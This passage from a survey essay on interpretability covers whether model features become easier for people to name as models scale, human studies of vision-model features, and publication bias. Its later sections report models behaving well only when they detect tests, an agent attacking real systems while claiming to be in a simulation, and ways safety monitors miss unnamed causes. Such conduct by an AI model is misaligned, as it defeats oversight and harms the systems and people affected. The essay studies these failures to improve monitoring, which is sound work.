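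Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this local agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be only loosely related to it because the collection contains nothing closer. When they expanded the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches it with captions about the same make. Agreement held steady when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the contents differently. They also found that agreement rose with better language models, but that this improvement levelled off among recent ones.

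Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reopened the question of global convergence in *From Plato to Aristotle* by showing that the CKA trend can disappear because of how the correction handles the highest score over all layers. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they used a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end. They also attributed at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues reported to ten neighbours covering shorter distances in a larger collection.

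The evidence that models share broad categories is therefore stronger than the evidence for either global convergence or fine-grained agreement. This is mildly encouraging because people have names for many broad categories, but these comparisons did not test whether people could name the features.

### Nine vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this question with human participants. They had reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret, because a network with more capacity might give each feature its own unit instead of using superposition. Their nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

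Participants took the same kind of test as in the 2024 comparison of neurons with dictionary directions, choosing which of two new images belonged with those that strongly activated a unit. The researchers tested 84 units from each model and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither model size nor the amount of training data made a meaningful difference, and more accurate models were not easier to understand. People did slightly worse on units from ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than on units from GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine models.

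The 80% came from an easy test, where the new images were those that activated the unit most and least. In two of the models, the researchers also used images that produced slightly less extreme activity, and performance dropped sharply. Units that scored well on the easy test did not necessarily score well on the harder one, so the easy test's scores are weak evidence of how well people understood a unit's whole behaviour.

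### A flaw in the forced-choice test

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do on this test without understanding the unit, just by rejecting the new image that resembles the weak ones. They replaced the strong images with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000). These carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have been right half the time.

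| Model | Original score | Score with uninformative images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 80% | 53.6% | 26 |

When the scores are compared with these baselines, the order of the two models reverses. The other seven models could have different baselines too, so Zimmermann and colleagues' ranking is uncertain. The same flaw could affect the 2024 comparison, except in the experiment that matched images by subject.

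### Pointing and describing

For their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which serve as a starting point for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text.

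The researchers trained an SAE on the final layer of each model. For each of 559 photographs of varied subjects, they chose the three latents that mattered most to each model's classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per model. For each latent, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated it, along with heatmaps showing where it was active.

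In the first task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap with a lower value than the spot they clicked, and $p_\mu$ the share below the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2mm] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

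A click on a spot with average activity scores 0.5. If 60% of the heatmap is below average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.875.

In the second task, participants wrote a short description of the latent and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to score each description's "plausibility", meaning how well it matched the parts of the photographs that most activated the latent. They also measured how similar people's descriptions of the same latent were. They recruited about 440 people and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table shows average confidence and median scores for the other three measures, with clicks multiplied by 100.

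| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility look small partly because scores fall in a narrow range, from an average of 0.19 for descriptions matched with the wrong latents to about 0.35 for the highest scores.

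People felt most confident about DINOv2, although they did worst on the clicking task with that model and agreed least about what its latents meant. A researcher who chooses a model because its features seem clear could therefore pick one of the hardest to understand.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do well partly by developing "superhuman" features that people can't easily understand, but their experiment doesn't test this. Another possible explanation is that supervised training rewards a network for separating categories that people have already named. ViT-B scored higher than ViT-S, so size might help when the training method stays similar, although this is only one pair and ViT-B's dictionary was twice as large.

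### What predicted the scores

Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's scores and how well the models classified images, divided them into regions or identified which parts belong to the same object. But six models are too few to rule out a relationship. The correlations with classifying images and dividing them into regions were all negative, and even a correlation of −0.77 was not statistically significant. More capable models could therefore have features that are considerably harder to understand.

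Two properties did predict the scores. The first was locality, or how concentrated a latent's activity is in one part of the image. To measure it, the researchers added up the absolute values of a heatmap's *n* pixels, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, and rescaled the result, *r*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i |x_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}, \qquad H = \frac{\sqrt{n}-r}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

*H* is 0 if every pixel has the same value and 1 if only one pixel is active. If two of four pixels are equally active and the other two are inactive, it is 0.59. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with clicks, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. People can more easily tell what a latent responds to when it is active only on a dog's nose than when it is active across half the picture.

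DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicks. Changing the training objective might therefore make features easier to understand, though the two models differ in other ways. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar effect among individual units and found no reliable relationship. Both results can be right, since theirs is about individual units and the DINO result is about averages for whole models.

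The second property was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, this agreement correlated at about 0.85 with all three scores. On another, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict the scores.

The evidence is stronger for locality than for broad similarity. The researchers report 27 correlations between model properties and people's scores, so one or two would pass a 5% test by chance, and the significant results for broad similarity pass only narrowly. Still, the broad similarity result fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that models mostly share broad categories. If people also use those categories, the most widely shared features may be among the easiest to name.

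### Evidence from language models

The vision results may not hold for language models. Almost all the models Colin and colleagues tested were about the same size, and the vision models in both studies were far smaller than today's leading language models. Locality could also work differently in text. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks often respond to just a few tokens and are easy to label, so a model could have many local, nameable features without having learned much.

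The most direct evidence for language models supports the view that more capable models have features that are easier to name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dravid and others in which groups of neurons that recur across models became more selective and less polysemantic as the models grew. But these neurons may not be typical of a model, and a selective neuron can still be hard to describe.

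*SAIF* (2025), which studies how models follow instructions, is weaker evidence that larger models have clearer features. Its smallest SAEs found easily interpreted features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B but almost none in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. However, a larger SAE, with 65,000 latents instead of 16,000, worked well on Gemma-2-2B too, so the smaller model did have such features and the first SAE had missed them.

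Combining label scores from different studies is also risky. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the labelling procedure account for most of the variation in scores. A newer labelling model can make features seem easier to name even if the network under study hasn't changed.

### An experiment across model sizes

A better test would use language models that differ only in size, trained on the same data in the same way. Researchers would save copies of each model during training so they could also compare models of the same size with different levels of ability. They would train dictionaries of several sizes on each copy and compare those with similar reconstruction errors. If the dictionaries were all the same size, a larger model's features might look vague only because several had to share one latent.

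People would then describe a sample of latents and mark the words in new texts that they expect to activate each one. The sample should include both random latents and those that most affect the model's output, and the texts should include weak activations as well as strong ones. Each model would need its own baseline from uninformative examples, and a copy with random weights for comparison. If language models also wrote descriptions, the same model should describe the latents of every network.

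The researchers could also check whether latents that appear in many models are easier to describe than latents found in only one. If they aren't, further convergence between models would give little reason to expect more features that people can name.

The last part would use tasks on which the smaller models do worse than human experts and the larger ones do better. If the optimists are right, people should be able to describe a growing share of the important latents, even after the models surpass the experts. That share should instead start to fall around then if Hewitt and colleagues are right, especially among latents that matter when a model solves a problem the experts can't. Researchers would then need to test whether people could learn the missing concepts if given longer descriptions and time to practise with examples.

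## How the need for names decides what gets studied

Published papers would be a poor source of latents for an experiment like that, because researchers usually favour features that already have names when they choose what to study, test and write about.

### From a dictionary to a published example

Suppose a team wants to study a dictionary of 100,000 latents. It starts by choosing a target concept, such as deception, for which it can write examples. It then needs a benchmark with right answers, and somebody has to choose the benchmark's concepts. AxBench, for example, took its 500 concepts from the published labels of latents, so it could not include a concept that no label mentioned. The team will probably discard latents whose labels score badly, and it will put its clearest cases in the paper.

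Published examples cover only a tiny fraction of a dictionary's latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reviews a 2024 study by Templeton and others at Anthropic, in which the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. The features they presented include the Golden Gate Bridge, transit infrastructure, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Even 3,400 examples would have been only one latent in 10,000, and the researchers believed that the dictionary was far too small to be complete.

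Each of these choices is sensible by itself, since a benchmark needs right answers and readers learn little from an example that nobody can explain. The invented figures below show the effect the choices can have in combination. Half of the latents in the dictionary are nameable, and these are more likely to be kept at each stage. Some unnamed latents are also kept, because a language model will write a label for any latent.

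| Stage | Nameable latents left | Unnamed latents left | Nameable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| Seem related to the chosen topic | 10,000 | 5,000 | 67% |
| Seem to match a concept in the benchmark | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% |
| Have a label with a good score | 4,000 | 200 | 95% |
| Appear in the paper | 40 | 1 | 98% |

If $p_i$ is the share of nameable latents that survive stage *i* and $q_i$ is the share of unnamed ones, then

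$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \prod_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The four ratios are 2, 2.5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 40. No single filter is very strict, but together they turn even odds into 40 to 1.

The same filters would produce examples that were 82% nameable from a dictionary that was 10% nameable, and 99.7% nameable from one that was 90% nameable. In a paper with ten examples, that is a difference of about two nameable examples. Readers can therefore learn little about the dictionary from the examples unless the researchers also report how many latents they discarded at each stage, and why.

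Selecting latents by score also inflates the scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem in brain research, where researchers reported very strong correlations between brain activity and behaviour from non-independent analyses. This inflation could be large for labels. In the model where van der Ben and colleagues traced 18% of the variation in detection scores to lasting differences between latents, a latent that scores 10 points above average in one sample should score only about 2 points above average in the next.

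### The puzzle of familiar features

Pierucci and colleagues note that networks can encode information in a huge number of ways, including directions, circles, hierarchies and patterns spread over many neurons. Yet the representations researchers report are of things like gender, grammatical number, place, time, sentiment, truth, refusal and personality. They call this puzzle a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen other civilisations if the universe has room for so many.

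Unfamiliar features may be absent from papers because researchers mostly look for familiar ones. Many methods start from a named concept, and researchers commonly judge unsupervised methods by whether the results have readable labels.

The number of possible representations does little to make it puzzling that papers report familiar features, because training doesn't choose representations at random. Similarly, almost every possible sequence of letters is gibberish, but libraries contain little of it because people don't write at random. Pierucci and colleagues accept that language models should share many categories with people, since they learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. The rival explanation is that papers report familiar features mostly because those are the features most common in models.

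### Testing the two explanations

If researchers find mostly familiar features because those are what they search for, a survey that doesn't select units for being nameable should find far fewer nameable ones. The best evidence against this is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. It reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and only 2–4% were not yet understood.

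These figures are a large change from 2023, when the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata, who also worked on *Zoom In* and on OpenAI's automated labels, now thinks the field misread its early examples of superposition. In Cammarata's view, many neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings gained them step by step, each related to the one before. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic. If Cammarata is right, researchers had not looked closely enough at many of the units that once seemed impossible to name.

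The audit's results depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activity counts, and Cammarata warns against treating the numbers as precise. Plausible labels can be wrong, or fit an untrained network just as well, so the audit would be more convincing if it included a copy of the network with random weights for comparison.

The texts used to study neurons also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's reasons for treating neurons as interpretable. One is that in models that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%. But testingthewaters also points out that researchers took up interpretability partly to explain unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A neuron with one clear role on ordinary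 text could have another in those situations, and an average over ordinary text would barely show it.

Models that learn from something other than human text offer another test. Pierucci and colleagues describe TweetyBERT, which learned notes, syllables and phrases directly from recordings of canaries, and Dolph2Vec, which recovered dolphins' signature whistles. Biologists already had names for these units. The models didn't learn them from human text, so either the units are natural ones that any good learner would find, or researchers checked mainly for units they already knew. Both explanations are probably partly true.

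There is some evidence that familiarity depends on continued contact with human language. In a study by Lee, Cho and Kiela, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, agents learned to communicate in a human language and were then rewarded only for completing a task. The messages remained useful to the agents but drifted from ordinary language. Kottur and others found that agents could achieve near-perfect results with messages that people could hardly interpret. These findings concern messages, not internal features, but they suggest that features could also become less familiar as models spend more of their training on task rewards.

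On balance, the evidence slightly favors the rival explanation for most of a language model's units. But the audit is the only one of these results that comes close to counting them, and it weights every unit equally, even though a few per cent of unexplained neurons could matter a great deal.

### Sampling before labelling

A better test would choose features by their effect on the model before anyone sees a label. Pierucci and colleagues' protocol also leaves interpretation until last, but it is designed to find candidates for unfamiliar representations. Estimating how common such representations are would also require a random sample.

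Researchers would first remove latents one at a time and record how much each removal changes the model's output probabilities on a fixed set of tasks. They would group the latents by the size of this effect, draw a random sample from each group and publish the list. People and language models would try to describe the sampled latents only after the list was published, within fixed time and word limits. The final report would cover every latent on the list, including those that nobody managed to describe.

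The results need weighting, because a latent from a small group has a better chance of selection. Let $d_i$ be latent *i*'s effect, $\pi_i$ its chance of selection, and $n_i$ equal to 1 if a description predicts it well and 0 otherwise. For a sample *S*, the nameable share of the total effect is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} d_i n_i / \pi_i}{\sum_{i \in S} d_i / \pi_i}.$$

Here is an invented example with 100,000 latents.

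| Group | Latents | Effect of each | Sampled | Nameable in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| Weak | 99,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 95 |

About 95% of the latents are nameable, but they account for only 77% of the total effect. The sample doesn't need to be very large. With 100 strong latents, the estimate of 60% could easily be off by ten points either way, and with 400 it would be off by about five.

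To separate the two explanations, researchers would also search the same dictionary in the usual way, by choosing a concept, filtering by label score and picking examples. If 98% of the features found this way were nameable, the search would account for most of the familiarity if only 50% of the random sample were nameable, but very little of it if 95% were.

The last step is to vary the training. Researchers could repeat the sampling on a network of the same design trained on birdsong or weather records, with specialists in those subjects writing the descriptions. They could also sample a language model before and after long training on task rewards. If human text makes features familiar, the nameable share should be lower in the network trained on birdsong or weather, and it should fall in the language model after the reward training.

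A dictionary contains only what a sparse method can find, so the sample should also include neurons and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

### What surveys and laboratories treat as priorities

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues does not list this kind of census among its open problems. They consider evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the most pressing gaps, and say that researchers have hardly tested the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. They also point to the lack of work on models other than transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. They come closest to unnamed features when they ask how much information researchers lose in translating a network into human terms, and whether a labelled feature reflects the network or the person who labelled it. Human interpretability is one of the five standards they propose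 for judging research, and an unnamed feature would tend to do badly on it, however well it did on the other four.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and turned to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. The team now thinks it would have learned faster from "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE latents to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

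The team's main example of the new approach starts from a named concept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Without the concept of "evaluation awareness", nobody could have built that vector in the usual way, and the score of zero would have been misleading.

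Critics object to how such standards select research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that work on a model's internals takes extra resources but competes with methods that only look at inputs and outputs, so the projects that survive are those that beat these methods, whether or not they produced any understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post worried that planning around near-term impact would discourage research driven by curiosity.

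This is a particular risk for unnamed features, because the first result about one is likely to show only that it exists and affects something, with no obvious use. But a proxy task doesn't require a name for the feature. If the task is to predict which agents will ignore an instruction, an unnamed latent that predicts this well should count as a success. The DeepMind team's complaint about its own SAE work is also fair, since the team learned little about what SAEs were good for from a lower reconstruction error.

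Anthropic's interpretability team announced a related change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on breaking networks into parts and explaining them fully, but now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes its written reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. The team also needs to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents.

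Lindsey writes that fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation tools, but they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence. Researchers using these tools don't have to choose a concept before they look, which removes one limit on what they study. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. But because the tools produce text, they still misdescribe or omit whatever text can't express.

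### Monitors for named categories

A missing category could do the most harm in a safety monitor. Probes for deception and refusal don't cover a problem that nobody thought to specify. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that combines oversight, available tools, uncertainty and progress on a task in a way that matches no familiar motive. If this feature helped determine what an agent did, probes for deception, power-seeking and self-preservation could all miss it.

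A real case illustrates the difficulty of naming what determines a model's actions, though it is not offered as evidence of an unfamiliar representation. In 2026 Anthropic investigated tests in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a mistake in the setup let them reach real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Making the truth clearer did not reliably stop the attacks on those systems, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. The label "believes this is a simulation" is easy to write but may not describe what determined the model's actions.

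Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how labels can mislead a safety team. After extra safety training, the team examines the 1,000 SAE latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model is safer. But the team never looked at a latent with a harmless description that may have contributed to deception. Barez and colleagues recommend that conclusions state how much of the model was searched, for instance that a search found no deception mechanism among the 10% of components with the highest scores.

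The summary of Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, as long as other methods fill the gaps. If the model used every concept equally often, this would cover 81% of cases. But if the tools work best on features with names, the other 19% would mostly involve features without names, and other methods based on the same names would have gaps in the same places.

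Barez and colleagues describe a kind of monitor that learns what activations look like during normal behaviour and flags unusual ones. It could catch a problem whose cause nobody has named, but it could also flag text just because it is in a rare language or is a strange poem. If a service handled a million responses a day and the monitor flagged 0.1% of them, people would have 1,000 alarms a day to check, with no labels showing what might be wrong.

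### Is it enough to watch for harmful effects?

One reply is that people can recognise a harm without naming its cause, because people define harms in human categories. Deleting someone's files, attacking a computer or explaining how to make a weapon is harmful whatever features led to it, so a monitor that checks an agent's actions covers both named and unnamed causes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* draws a similar conclusion from the unreliability of SAE features, recommending that researchers prioritise predicting and controlling a model's output over interpreting its internal representations.

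This is a good argument for monitoring actions, and it answers much of the worry about unnamed motives. It works less well when the effect comes too late or is hard to recognise. An action monitor may detect an attack only after it has begun, and a subtle flaw in code may look like an honest mistake. Tests of Sonnet 4.5 show another weakness, because if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, its behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

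Researchers can also train internal monitors on outcomes. For example, they could sort past runs by whether an agent deleted files without permission, and train a probe on its activations from before it acted. They would have to name the harm but not the features that precede it, so the probe could use unnamed features as easily as named ones. But the probe needs examples of the harm, and there may be none for the worst harms.
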